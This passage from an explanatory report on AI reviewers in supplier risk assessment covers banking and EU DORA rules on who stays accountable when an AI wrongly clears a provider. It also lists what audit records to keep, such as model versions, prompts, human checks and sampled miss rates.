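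In practice the third position depends on the second, because someone has to keep comparing a sample of the AI's findings with careful human verdicts to know that it still does better alone. The two positions disagree mainly about critical answers, where supporters of testing and sampling would keep a human check and supporters of the third view would drop it if the comparisons showed that the AI did better alone.

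### Who stays responsible

An organisation that acts on a wrong clearance usually can't pass the responsibility on to the software. According to the University of Auckland's article, Deloitte had to refund part of its fee to the Australian government over a report containing mistakes that AI had allegedly made. A company may be able to claim compensation from the AI reviewer's vendor if the contract allows it, but customers and regulators will normally still hold the company accountable.

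The guidance on third-party risk that the US federal banking agencies issued in June 2023 covers all of a bank's third-party relationships, according to RegReport's *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies* (2023). It was still in place at the beginning of December 2026. The agencies proposed a replacement in September and have extended the comment deadline to 16 December, as Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports. They plan to withdraw the 2023 guidance once the new version is final.

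The proposed guidance is non-binding, but Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks would remain liable for what their service providers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. A bank that approved a provider because an AI reviewer mistakenly cleared it would presumably be no less liable than if an employee had made the mistake.

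Much of the proposal resembles the cost rule. It would drop the separate category of "critical activities" and have banks focus on the likelihood and size of the harm from a relationship. Banks could decide not to keep extensive inventories of low-risk suppliers, such as those that provide clerical or office support. Examiners would consider a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk, which gives banks more freedom and more reason to be able to explain that judgment.

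The banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 (FDIC, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that the new version explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks therefore won't find a standard there for testing AI reviewers, but the exclusion doesn't make an untested tool safe to rely on.

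Banks would keep their responsibility even if they shared the work of evaluating technology providers. Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* describes a plan to certify each provider once for many banks, based on evaluations by independent assessors. Participation would be voluntary, and a certificate would not be a regulator's endorsement.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under the regulation as it took effect, a firm that buys IT services remains fully responsible for meeting its own obligations. It must also assess IT providers before signing a contract and keep a register of its IT service contracts. These rules would cover the payroll software company but not a supplier that only delivers paper.

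### What to record

After a leak, an investigator will ask whether the company had good reason to rely on the clearance when it did. A record that "an analyst reviewed the finding" doesn't show that it did. Williams makes the same point about signatures on court filings, which show that somebody accepted responsibility but not that the review worked.

For each finding, the software can automatically store most of what an investigator would need:

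- the question, the answer, the requirement and the exact versions of the attachments
- the model version, the prompt and the passages the model received
- the finding, its citations and its stated confidence
- who checked it, which pages they opened, their own verdict and any later change

Williams recommends attaching similar details to test results, including the type of task, the type and length of the documents, and the tool's version. Without these details, a team may assume that a good result on short policies also applies to 90-page audit reports. New York's courts already keep the prompts that judges and court staff enter as records that auditors can examine.

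If nobody read an answer, the record should give the reason. For the stationery supplier, it might read: "This answer was cleared without human review. The question is low-risk, with an estimated loss of $100. The miss rate was below 1% in a November sample of 299 from the same model version. The head of supplier risk accepted this." For the payroll company's backups, the record should name the person who read the whole SOC 2 report and list any evidence from outside the file.

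The team should also keep a record of the tolerable error rate and the date it was set, the sampling plan, and every test the AI reviewer failed, because a file that contains only successful tests will look selective. Williams notes that a high share of outputs accepted at first review may reflect either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. The time spent on each check helps to distinguish the two. For example, a log entry showing that an analyst approved forty clearances in ten minutes is evidence that nobody checked them.

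Finally, the team should record problems discovered later and trace them back to the original findings. A supplier's breach notice or a failed restore test can show that a clearance was wrong, and the team can use these cases to improve its values for q and L the next time it decides what to check.
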